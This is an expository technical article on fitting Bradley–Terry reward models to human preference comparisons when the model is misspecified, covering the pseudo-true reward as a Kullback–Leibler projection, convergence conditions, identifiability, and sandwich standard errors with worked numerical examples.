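# Misspecified Bradley–Terry estimation and the pseudo-true reward

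## Reward models and what the Bradley–Terry model assumes

Misspecified Bradley–Terry estimation means fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons that the model cannot reproduce. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a numerical score and uses the scores of two items to calculate the probability that one beats the other. Developers of language models use it to turn human judgements that one answer is better than another into a reward model, a function that maps a prompt and a response to a number. They then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. When no reward function available to the model matches the human judgements, the estimate still converges as data accumulate, but to the closest available approximation. This approximation is called the pseudo-true reward, and it may differ from the reward the developers had in mind.

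The model is much older than its use in AI. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with first proposing it in 1929 for chess competition. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 through taste testing, where people find it easier to compare a few samples at a time than to judge many. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought the method to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. People picked the better of two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the paper likens the resulting rewards to Elo ratings in chess, whose differences predict who wins. For mathematics and code, developers can now often replace human judgement with automatic checkers, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from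 Human Feedback*, point out that such checkers do not directly capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of responses, and then they optimize a policy against it. The policy is the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers usually start from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors supplied its demonstrations and comparisons. For the comparisons, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

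Write $p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ for the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. Under the Bradley–Terry model some reward $r$ satisfies

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the first response's reward minus the second's is the log-odds that the first is preferred. A difference of 0 gives an even chance, 1 gives 73%, and 2.2 gives 90%.

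Maximum likelihood picks the reward under which the observed choices are most probable. With $y_w$ for the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other one, this amounts to minimizing the logistic loss

$$\mathcal L(r)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the comparisons in the data. If the model gave the actual winner a 90% chance, the comparison adds 0.11 to the loss before averaging. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 10% it adds 2.30. In the simplest version the reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features that a pretrained language model computes (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). The fit is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two feature vectors, as Liu and colleagues explain.

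The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding any amount $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the reward so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. The constant does not change which policy is best, since it raises all responses to a prompt equally, but it does affect whether a policy meets a requirement such as "average welfare must exceed 5". *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that such a threshold needs a zero point for the scale, which pairwise preferences cannot supply, while a required improvement over a baseline policy needs no zero point.

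The second stage needs a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a forecaster believes it is fair, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)\approx 0.37$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This is also the forecaster's average extra logistic loss per toss compared with someone who knows the true probability. The order of the distributions matters. If the coin is fair and the forecaster believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.51 nats.

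Developers then look for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the fitted reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy (the model before preference optimization), and $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output.

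This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimizing the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\hat r/\beta$. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. Dividing these products by their sum $Z(x)$ makes them a probability distribution,

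$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

and what remains to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the minimum lies where the divergence is zero, at $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

Small reward errors matter because the exponent divides the reward by $\beta$, which is usually small. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often and the fitted reward favours one of them by 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that annotators prefer that response 52.5% of the time, but with $\beta=0.05$ the optimal policy produces it 88% of the time. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models. Anthropic's researchers used a much lower value, 0.001, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning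 from Human Feedback* (2022), and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1. Values of $\beta$ from different projects are only loosely comparable because reward models differ in their range. A finite training run also may not reach the optimal policy $\pi_\beta$.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to merge the two stages. Solving it for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Their method, direct preference optimization, therefore fits the policy to the comparisons by logistic loss without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula.

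### Three assumptions under one symbol

Theoretical work on this pipeline usually makes three claims about a single "true reward" $r^*$: comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r^*$, the candidate rewards include $r^*$, and the best policy is the one that is optimal under $r^*$. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes all three. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) combines the first two into one condition, "linear reward realizability", and calls it standard. Each of the three claims can fail while the others hold.

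The Bradley–Terry model assumes that some reward, however complicated, reproduces $p^*$ through the logistic formula. This is a strong restriction. Ten responses to a prompt form 45 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own preference probability, but the model has only nine free numbers. The log odds of preferring A to C must equal the log odds of preferring A to B plus the log odds of preferring B to C. Three flatmates choosing dinner can violate this rule. Ann ranks Thai over pizza over curry, Ben ranks pizza over curry over Thai, and Cem ranks curry over Thai over pizza. A randomly drawn flatmate prefers Thai to pizza with probability 2/3, pizza to curry with probability 2/3, and curry to Thai with probability 2/3. No three scores can produce these probabilities, although each flatmate's preferences are consistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles and differences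 between annotators as the ways in which human preferences violate the model.

Bradley reports that the Bradley–Terry model usually fitted his early data from food technology and consumer testing. In one taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons, the lack-of-fit statistic was 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, which is no evidence against the model. When the fit was poor, some items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. But this lack-of-fit test needs many judgements of the same pair (one pair in that experiment had 140), which preference data for language models seldom contain.

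The Bradley–Terry formula can still fit pooled data well when annotators disagree. In a small example from 1952, two tasters each compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times per pair. One taster chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. When the results were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and a test on these counts found no preference. A test for disagreement between the tasters gave 8.50 on two degrees of freedom, which is significant at the 5% level. Averaging the two tasters' fitted probabilities gives the first diet a 43% chance of beating the third. The additive rule, applied to the other two averaged pairs, predicts 44%, so a single set of scores describes the pool well even though it describes neither taster.

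Agreement rates alone do not show whether labelers disagree because they make random errors or because they have different preferences. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A pool would agree at about that rate if everyone independently picked the better response 84% of the time, or if 84% of people always wanted one response and 16% always wanted the other.

Realizability is the claim that the reward class, the set of reward functions that the fitted model can express, contains the reward that generated the comparisons. Suppose most people prefer one spoonful of sugar in their coffee to none or two. Scores of 0, 1 and 0 for none, one and two spoonfuls may reproduce their choices exactly. If the score must be a constant times the number of spoonfuls, no constant can reproduce those choices, because the score cannot be highest at one spoonful. Reward models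 for language use far richer features. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* defends the linear assumption on the grounds that developers commonly train only a final layer on a fixed representation. This shows that the assumption is convenient, but, as *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* cautions, fitting a linear layer does not establish that the true reward is linear in those features.

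The remaining claim is that the comparisons reflect the reward the designers want to raise. A hospital canteen might ask patients to compare soups and find that they reliably prefer the saltier one. Even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and the reward class contains the patients' reward, that reward would still favour salt, while the dietitian wants to lower blood pressure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned utility as a surrogate that researchers tacitly assume to have the same optimal policy as the true reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also distinguishes the human preferences that a reward model approximates from the unobserved true reward.

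The labelers for InstructGPT had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the users intended. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training, but in the final evaluations it asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about. Even a reward model that fit the training comparisons perfectly would therefore have reflected a somewhat different goal from the one used in the final evaluations.

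### Estimation error and approximation error

From this point $r^*$ means the quantity that the policy should raise, whether or not it generated the comparisons. Let $r^\dagger$ be the pseudo-true reward, the member of the reward class whose Bradley–Terry probabilities are closest to $p^*$ in average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average runs over the comparison distribution $\mu$, which records how often each prompt and pair of responses appears in the data. Under conditions that belong to the derivation of this limit, $\hat r$ converges to $r^\dagger$. The error of a fitted reward then splits into two parts, with all three rewards understood up to a constant for each prompt:

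$$\hat r-r^*=\underbrace{(\hat r-r^\dagger)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(r^\dagger-r^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

The coffee example shows the difference between estimation error and approximation error. Suppose the true scores for zero, one and two spoonfuls are 0, 1 and 0, the fitted score is $\eta$ times the number of spoonfuls, and the three pairs appear equally often. The data support positive and negative values of $\eta$ equally, so the best value is $\eta=0$. The estimate typically misses zero by about 0.14 with 100 comparisons and by about 0.014 with 10,000. This is estimation error, which more data remove. At $\eta=0$, the model predicts that one spoonful is preferred to none 50% of the time, but the true probability is 73%. This gap is approximation error, and more comparisons from the same distribution would not reduce it.

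Many authors use "approximation error" only for the limits of the reward class. Here $r^*$ is defined as the designers' goal, so the term also covers error that arises because no reward reproduces the preferences or because annotators want something else. Liu and colleagues add that the average size of the error is the wrong measure once optimization begins. A policy that maximizes $\hat r$ favors responses that $\hat r$ scores highly, including those it scores too highly, and many of these may be rare or absent in the comparisons.

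Most guarantees for learning from comparisons bound the estimation error and assume that the approximation error is zero. These include guarantees based on confidence regions around the fitted reward and guarantees for pessimism, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over all rewards compatible with the data. If one of the three assumptions fails, such a bound may still hold for $r^\dagger$ while the policy it certifies loses value under $r^*$. The question is which guarantees still hold when an assumption fails, and whether they hold for $r^\dagger$ or $r^*$.

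## The pseudo-true reward as a Kullback–Leibler projection

Statisticians call a closest fit such as the pseudo-true reward $r^\dagger$ a projection, by analogy with the point on a plane nearest to a point outside it. Here the average Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces distance.

### Splitting the expected loss

Take a single prompt and a single pair of responses. Let $p$ be the actual probability that an annotator prefers the first response, and let $q_r=\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$ be the probability that the reward $r$ predicts. The logistic loss is $-\log q_r$ if the annotator picks the first response and $-\log(1-q_r)$ otherwise, so its expected value is $-p\log q_r-(1-p)\log(1-q_r)$. Adding and subtracting $p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ splits this into two parts:

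$$\underbrace{-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)}_{H(p)}\;+\;\underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q_r}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q_r}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_r)}.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how divided annotators are about the pair. It is 0 when they all agree and 0.69 when they split evenly. Averaging over $\mu$ gives

$$\mathcal L(r)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[H(p^*)\big]+\mathbb E_\mu\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q_r)\big].$$

The entropy term does not depend on $r$, so the reward that minimizes the expected loss also minimizes the average divergence and is, by definition, $r^\dagger$. The same algebra works for any likelihood, as Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show. It also applies to direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss over the rewards that its policies imply.

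In the coffee example, where the model scores a cup at $\eta$ times the number of spoonfuls, disagreement among the drinkers contributes 0.619 to the expected loss whatever $\eta$ is. At $\eta=0$ the divergence adds 0.074. At $\eta=1$ the model predicts the choice between none and one spoonful perfectly, but its predictions for the other two pairs are so poor that the average divergence rises to 0.299.

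The result depends on how often each pair appears. The best value would be $\eta=1$ if the data contained only comparisons between zero spoonfuls and one, but $\eta=-1$ if they contained only comparisons between one and two. The pseudo-true reward therefore depends on how developers collected the data as well as on what people prefer. This dependence disappears when some reward in the class reproduces $p^*$ exactly, since that reward brings the divergence to zero on every pair.

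Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the decomposition without assuming that annotators have scores in mind. They start from the distribution of triplets in the data, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For any pair, they define the preference probability as the share of its triplets in which a given response is chosen. The expected loss is then a constant plus $Z$ times the average divergence, where $Z$ is the probability that the two responses in a triplet differ. Triplets with identical responses affect only the constant, because every reward gives those responses even odds. The theorem also applies when nobody compared the responses, for example when a developer labels a strong model's answers "chosen" and a weak model's answers "rejected". The fitted reward is then a projection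 of those labels, and the probabilities it approximates need not be those of any annotator.

Because the actual probability $p^*$ comes first in this divergence, overconfident predictions receive a large penalty. If annotators prefer a response 90% of the time, a prediction of 99.9% is penalized about as much as a prediction of 50%, because it gives almost no probability to a choice that people make one time in ten. With the order reversed, the penalty for the 99.9% prediction would be only about a fifth of the penalty for the 50% prediction. Only the formula identifies the divergence reliably, because authors disagree on whether to call $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q_r)$ forward or reverse, and on how to use "from" and "to". The Stanford notes define the divergence from $f$ to $g$ as $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f)$, while other authors use the same words for $\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g)$.

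### From a finite sample to the limit

The decomposition concerns the expected loss, but developers minimize the average loss over a finite sample. Classical proofs that the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true parameter as the sample grows assumed that the model contains the true distribution. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first asking, independently, what happens when it does not. Berk took a Bayesian approach. Huber, in 1967, gave very general conditions under which the estimate converges to a well-defined limit even when the model is wrong.

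The link to information theory came separately, from Akaike (1973). *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle* showed that maximum likelihood can be seen as optimizing an information-theoretic criterion in large samples, though Akaike assumed that the model contained the true distribution. White combined the two lines of work, emphasizing that a misspecified estimate converges to the member of the model with the smallest divergence from the truth, which Berk had mentioned only in passing. He also derived tests for misspecification and a way to draw inferences when the usual standard errors fail. His results concern models of whole observations, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives only the probability of each outcome given the pair. Vuong extended White's analysis to such conditional models in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*.

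The convergence argument starts from the law of large numbers. For a reward $r$ fixed before seeing any data, the average loss $\mathcal L_n(r)$ over $n$ independent comparisons approaches $\mathcal L(r)$ as $n$ grows. When one annotator ranks several responses at once, as was done for InstructGPT, the resulting pairs are not independent, but the law still applies across separate ranking tasks.

This is not enough for the fitted reward $\hat r$, because the developers choose it after seeing the data. Among many candidates, some will fit the sample well by luck. Suppose the data contain 1,000 pairs with no response in common, each judged once, and the class can give every response its own score. Then even if annotators chose by tossing coins, some reward in the class fits all 1,000 choices almost perfectly, though its expected loss may be very high.

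Uniform convergence rules this out. It requires the largest gap between $\mathcal L_n(r)$ and $\mathcal L(r)$, over all rewards in the class, to shrink to zero. If no gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathcal L(\hat r)\;\le\;\mathcal L_n(\hat r)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\mathcal L_n(r^\dagger)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\mathcal L(r^\dagger)+2\varepsilon.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\hat r$ has the lowest loss on the sample, and the other two hold because each gap is at most $\varepsilon$. The expected loss of the fitted reward therefore approaches the lowest value in the class. *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, Shalizi's review of White's 1994 book on the subject, notes how much of the book relies on uniform laws of this kind. For rewards between $-B$ and $B$, Pukdee and colleagues bound the largest gap by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ plus a measure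 of how well the class can fit random labels. The bound is not useful for a class that can fit any labels, such as the lookup table above.

A nearly minimal expected loss guarantees a reward near $r^\dagger$ only if every reward more than a given distance from $r^\dagger$ has an expected loss higher by at least some fixed amount. This condition makes $r^\dagger$ the unique minimizer. It holds for linear rewards with bounded weights whenever the compared pairs differ in every direction of the feature space, and the fitted reward then converges to $r^\dagger$.

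White cautioned that the limit may or may not be right about the quantities that interest the investigator. Geyer (2003) makes the same point in *5601 Notes*, where he explains that when the model is wrong, maximum likelihood estimates the best approximation within the model rather than the truth.

### When some reward fits exactly

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the projection loses nothing. Suppose that, once the prompt is fixed, the process that generates the data draws the chosen response from a distribution $p_+$ and, independently, the rejected response from a distribution $p_-$. If both can produce every response in the data, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with the reward

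$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose one model writes the chosen responses and produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another writes the rejected responses with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The triplet with A chosen and B rejected has probability $0.6\times0.3=0.18$, and the triplet with B chosen and A rejected has probability $0.3\times0.2=0.06$. A therefore wins 75% of its comparisons with B. The formula gives A a reward of 1.10 and B a reward of 0, which implies the same win rate because $\sigma(1.10)\approx0.75$.

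The converse holds only in a weaker form. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the preference probabilities, then independent draws from some pair of distributions would produce the same probabilities, but the data need not have come from such draws. Suppose a language model writes A and B equally often, developers draw two responses at random, and annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time. A is then chosen in 70% of triplets, and B is rejected in 70%. If the chosen and rejected responses were independent, A would be chosen and B rejected in 49% of triplets, but this happens in 45%. A Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of about 2.2 still fits the 90% preference exactly.

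This limits the condition's use as a diagnostic. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that standard tests of conditional independence could reveal misspecification in simple settings, and they warn about data in which the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one. Such editing makes the responses dependent, but in ordinary annotation data a test could reject independence even though the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Independence also guarantees only that some reward fits, and the reward class may not contain that reward.

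### A test with a known projection

Theory predicts that $\hat r$ approaches $r^\dagger$ even when the predicted probabilities stay wrong. To test this, Pukdee and colleagues needed preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model but have a known projection. They used 16 random vectors as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network with random weights assigned each prompt–response pair a reward between $-1$ and 1. In the well-specified setting, they generated comparisons from this reward. In the misspecified setting, they took up to 20 trios of responses per prompt and added a cycle to each, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A somewhat more often than before.

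The cycles leave the projection unchanged. If every response has its own score, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score of $y_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial r(x,y_i)}=\sum_{j\ne i}\mu(x,\{y_i,y_j\})\,\big[q_r(y_i\succ y_j)-p^*(y_i\succ y_j)\big].$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of $y_i$ is zero when the model predicts the right total number of wins for $y_i$. Adding a cycle to the preferences gives each response extra wins over one rival and equally many extra losses to another, so the totals stay the same and the original reward still minimizes the loss. In the simplest case, the three flatmates choosing dinner, the preferences are even odds plus a cycle. If each pair appears equally often, the projection gives Thai, pizza and curry the same score.

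Pukdee and colleagues then trained a network with the same architecture on samples of increasing size. The table gives averages over five runs. The reward error is the root-mean-square distance from $r^\dagger$, and the probability error is the average absolute gap between predicted and actual preference probabilities.

| Comparisons | Reward error, model right | Reward error, model wrong | Probability error, model right | Probability error, model wrong |
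|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.072 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward error falls to about 0.1 or below in both settings. The probability error ends more than twice as high when the model is wrong, because no reward can reproduce the cycles. These results agree with the theory but give little information about the speed of convergence. The sample grew 1,024-fold, which would cut an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ by a factor of 32. The reward errors fell by factors of only 2.5 and 3.5, perhaps partly because keeping scores between $-1$ and 1 limits the error even in small samples. The task was also easier than in practice, since the fitted network could represent the projection exactly. The experiment therefore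 tests preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry formula, but not a reward class that is too small.

### When the limit is infinite or not unique

Unanimous preferences have no finite projection. If everyone prefers A to B, raising the reward difference always lowers the loss, from 0.0067 at a difference of 5 to 0.00005 at 10, but no finite difference brings it to zero. The predicted probability that A is preferred converges to 1 as the reward difference grows without limit. For this reason, the exact-fit conditions of Pukdee and colleagues require finite odds on every pair.

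A finite sample can be unanimous even when the population is not. Ten annotators who each prefer A with probability 0.9 will all pick A 35% of the time. Rich reward classes make the problem worse. With the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, some linear reward gets all of 4,096 comparisons right, provided their feature differences are linearly independent. Scaling up that reward then pushes the loss towards zero.

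Developers can prevent this by bounding the reward, penalizing large weights or stopping training early. A finite limit then exists, but it depends partly on the bound or the penalty. If scores lie between $-1$ and 1, as in the experiment above, the predicted preference probability cannot exceed 88%.

The minimizer is undetermined when the comparisons don't link all the responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D for the same prompt, but never compare across the two pairs, adding 100 to the rewards of both A and B changes no prediction on the data. We therefore can't tell from the data whether A is better than C. In general, if each response has its own score, the scores are determined up to one common constant only if the graph linking every compared pair of responses is connected. Pukdee and colleagues measure connectivity by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian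 matrix, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. When this eigenvalue is positive but small, parts of the graph are only weakly linked, and the paper's bound on the estimation error is larger.

Preference data for language models often contain only two responses per prompt, so a graph of individual responses would consist almost entirely of isolated pairs. Shared features connect these pairs. If annotators prefer short answers on one prompt, a linear reward fitted to those comparisons applies the same weight on length to all other prompts. The reward class therefore assumes that annotators weight length equally across prompts, and these comparisons may not test that assumption.

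With neural networks, different rewards can tie for the lowest loss. Many settings of the weights also produce the same reward, for instance when two hidden units are swapped, but this is harmless. To see how different rewards can tie, suppose the coffee model allows only $\eta=1$ or $\eta=-1$, so more sugar must always be either better or worse. Both values have an average divergence of 0.299. In a large sample, which one fits slightly better depends on chance and can keep switching as more data arrive. One reward is highest at two spoonfuls and the other at none, though most people prefer one spoonful.

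With ties of this kind, the uniform-convergence argument still shows that the expected loss of $\hat r$ approaches the minimum. Under mild conditions, $\hat r$ then approaches the set of minimizers, but it need not converge to any one of them. Pukdee and colleagues bound the distance from $\hat r$ to a given minimizer for classes that do not contain the generating reward. Their bound allows for this lack of convergence because it includes a misspecification term that does not shrink as the sample grows. The term is unnecessary for a convex class, one that contains every weighted average of its members, because all minimizers then make the same predictions on the compared pairs.

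All these results also assume that training finds the lowest loss on the sample, but training a neural network may end at neither a global nor a local minimum. Geyer notes that statisticians use both local and global maxima of the likelihood and that different theorems apply to each.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a difference in probability. For a choice between two responses it states that $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\ge 2(p-q)^2$, and averaging over the comparison distribution gives

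$$\mathbb E_\mu\big|p^*-q_{r^\dagger}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q_{r^\dagger})\big]}.$$

If the average divergence is 0.02 nats, the predicted probabilities are off by at most 10 percentage points on average, and by 50 points or more on at most 4% of comparisons. In the coffee example, the divergence of 0.074 nats limits the average error to 19 points, and the actual average is 15.

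Developers usually cannot apply this bound because they do not observe the divergence. The loss on fresh comparisons estimates the sum of entropy and divergence. A loss of 0.69 might mean that annotators are evenly split on every pair and the model is perfect, or that annotators agree completely and the model assigns probability one half to every pair. Separating entropy from divergence requires several judgements of the same pair.

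Accurate probabilities do not imply accurate rewards either. If annotators prefer a response 99% of the time and the model predicts 99.9%, the divergence is only 0.014 nats, but the reward difference is too large by 2.3. This error is serious when $\beta = 0.05$, because the policy's exponent divides the reward by $\beta$.

The guarantee is weaker still for rare comparisons. If the average divergence is 0.02 nats, a group of pairs that makes up 1% of the data could have a divergence of 2 nats, which is large enough that Pinsker's inequality no longer constrains the predictions for those pairs. For pairs that never appear in the data, there is no bound, however small the average divergence is. If nobody tasted coffee with three spoonfuls of sugar, a reward class that scores each cup separately could give that cup a reward of 0 or 100 with the same expected loss, and a policy that maximizes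 the reward would serve that cup if its reward were 100.

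## Sampling error around the pseudo-true reward

With finite data, the fitted reward $\hat r$ differs from $r^\dagger$ by an amount that varies from sample to sample. For a linear reward, Huber and White's sandwich covariance formula gives the size of this error in large samples, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

### Deriving the sandwich covariance

Let $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, let $\eta^\dagger$ be the weights of $r^\dagger$, and let $\Delta\phi=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ be the feature difference of a compared pair. Let $z$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $s=\sigma(\eta^{\dagger\top}\Delta\phi)$ be the probability that $r^\dagger$ predicts for that choice. At $\eta^\dagger$, the logistic loss of one comparison has gradient $-(z-s)\Delta\phi$ and second-derivative matrix $s(1-s)\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top$. The gradient averages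 to zero because $\eta^\dagger$ minimizes the expected loss. Two matrices determine the sampling error:

$$J=\mathbb E_\mu\big[s(1-s)\,\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top\big],\qquad V=\mathbb E_\mu\big[(z-s)^2\,\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top\big].$$

$J$ measures how sharply the expected loss curves around its minimum, and $V$ measures how much the gradient varies from one comparison to the next.

The fitted weights $\hat\eta$ make the gradient of the average loss zero. Near $\eta^\dagger$ that gradient is approximately $g_n+J(\hat\eta-\eta^\dagger)$, where $g_n$ is its value at $\eta^\dagger$, so $\hat\eta-\eta^\dagger\approx-J^{-1}g_n$. By the central limit theorem, $g_n$ is approximately normal with covariance $V/n$. The fitted weights are therefore approximately normal around $\eta^\dagger$, with covariance

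$$\frac1n\,J^{-1}VJ^{-1}.$$

The name "sandwich" comes from $V$ sitting between two copies of $J^{-1}$. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, list the conditions for this result, mainly that the expected loss has a unique minimum inside the set of allowed weights and that $J$ and $V$ are invertible. The theory holds the number of features fixed while the data grow, so it is a poor guide for a reward with 4,096 features and only a few thousand comparisons. If annotators rank several responses at once, $V$ must use the summed gradient of each whole ranking.

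Standard software for logistic regression usually reports $J^{-1}/n$ instead, which is correct if $V=J$. For a given pair, the expected value of $(z-s)^2$ is $p^*(1-s)^2+(1-p^*)s^2$. Subtracting $s(1-s)$ and collecting terms gives

$$V-J=\mathbb E_\mu\big[(p^*-s)(1-2s)\,\Delta\phi\Delta\phi^\top\big].$$

The difference $V - J$ is zero if $r^\dagger$ predicts every preference probability correctly. If it predicts 96% for a pair on which 90% of annotators agree, both factors are negative and the pair raises $V$ above $J$. If it predicts 73% for such a pair, the factors have opposite signs and the pair lowers $V$. Overconfident predictions thus make the usual standard errors too small, and underconfident ones make them too large. Pairs with large feature differences have the most effect on $V - J$.

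In this example, the reward depends only on length, measured in hundreds of words. Half of the compared pairs differ by 100 words and half by 300. The table shows two ways annotators might respond to length, with standard errors for 1,000 comparisons.

| | Length difference hardly matters | Only large differences matter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annotators preferring the longer response, 100 words apart | 90% | 50% |
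| Annotators preferring the longer response, 300 words apart | 90% | 98% |
| Pseudo-true weight $\eta^\dagger$ | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Predictions of $r^\dagger$ for the two kinds of pair | 73%, 96% | 69%, 92% |
| Usual standard error | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Sandwich standard error | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| How often the usual 95% interval contains $\eta^\dagger$ | 87% | 99% |

Discrepancies in both directions also occur in real data. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) fitted an ordinary linear regression to the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The ratio of the sandwich standard error to the usual one ranged from 0.58 for median income to 1.84 for the percentage of industrial property. The coefficient for industrial property was 2.8 standard errors from zero using the usual estimate, which would count as clear evidence of an association,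 but only 1.5 using the sandwich estimate.

### White's information-matrix test

White turned the equality $V=J$ into a test of the model. The analyst estimates both matrices at the fitted weights and rejects the model if they differ by more than chance would explain. Unlike the lack-of-fit test that Bradley used for taste data, this test needs only one judgement of each pair, so it suits the preference data that language model developers usually have.

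The test can detect errors that do not show up in predictive accuracy. Golden and colleagues simulated binary outcomes from a logistic model with linear, squared and cubed terms of one variable. They then fitted a wrong model that omitted the linear and squared terms and added a square root and an irrelevant variable. Twice the total loss was 9,295.69 for the right model and 9,295.94 for the wrong one, and their estimated fit on new data also did not differ significantly. The estimates of $V$ and $J$ nevertheless differed considerably under the wrong model. A developer therefore cannot conclude from equal held-out loss that either of two reward models is correct.

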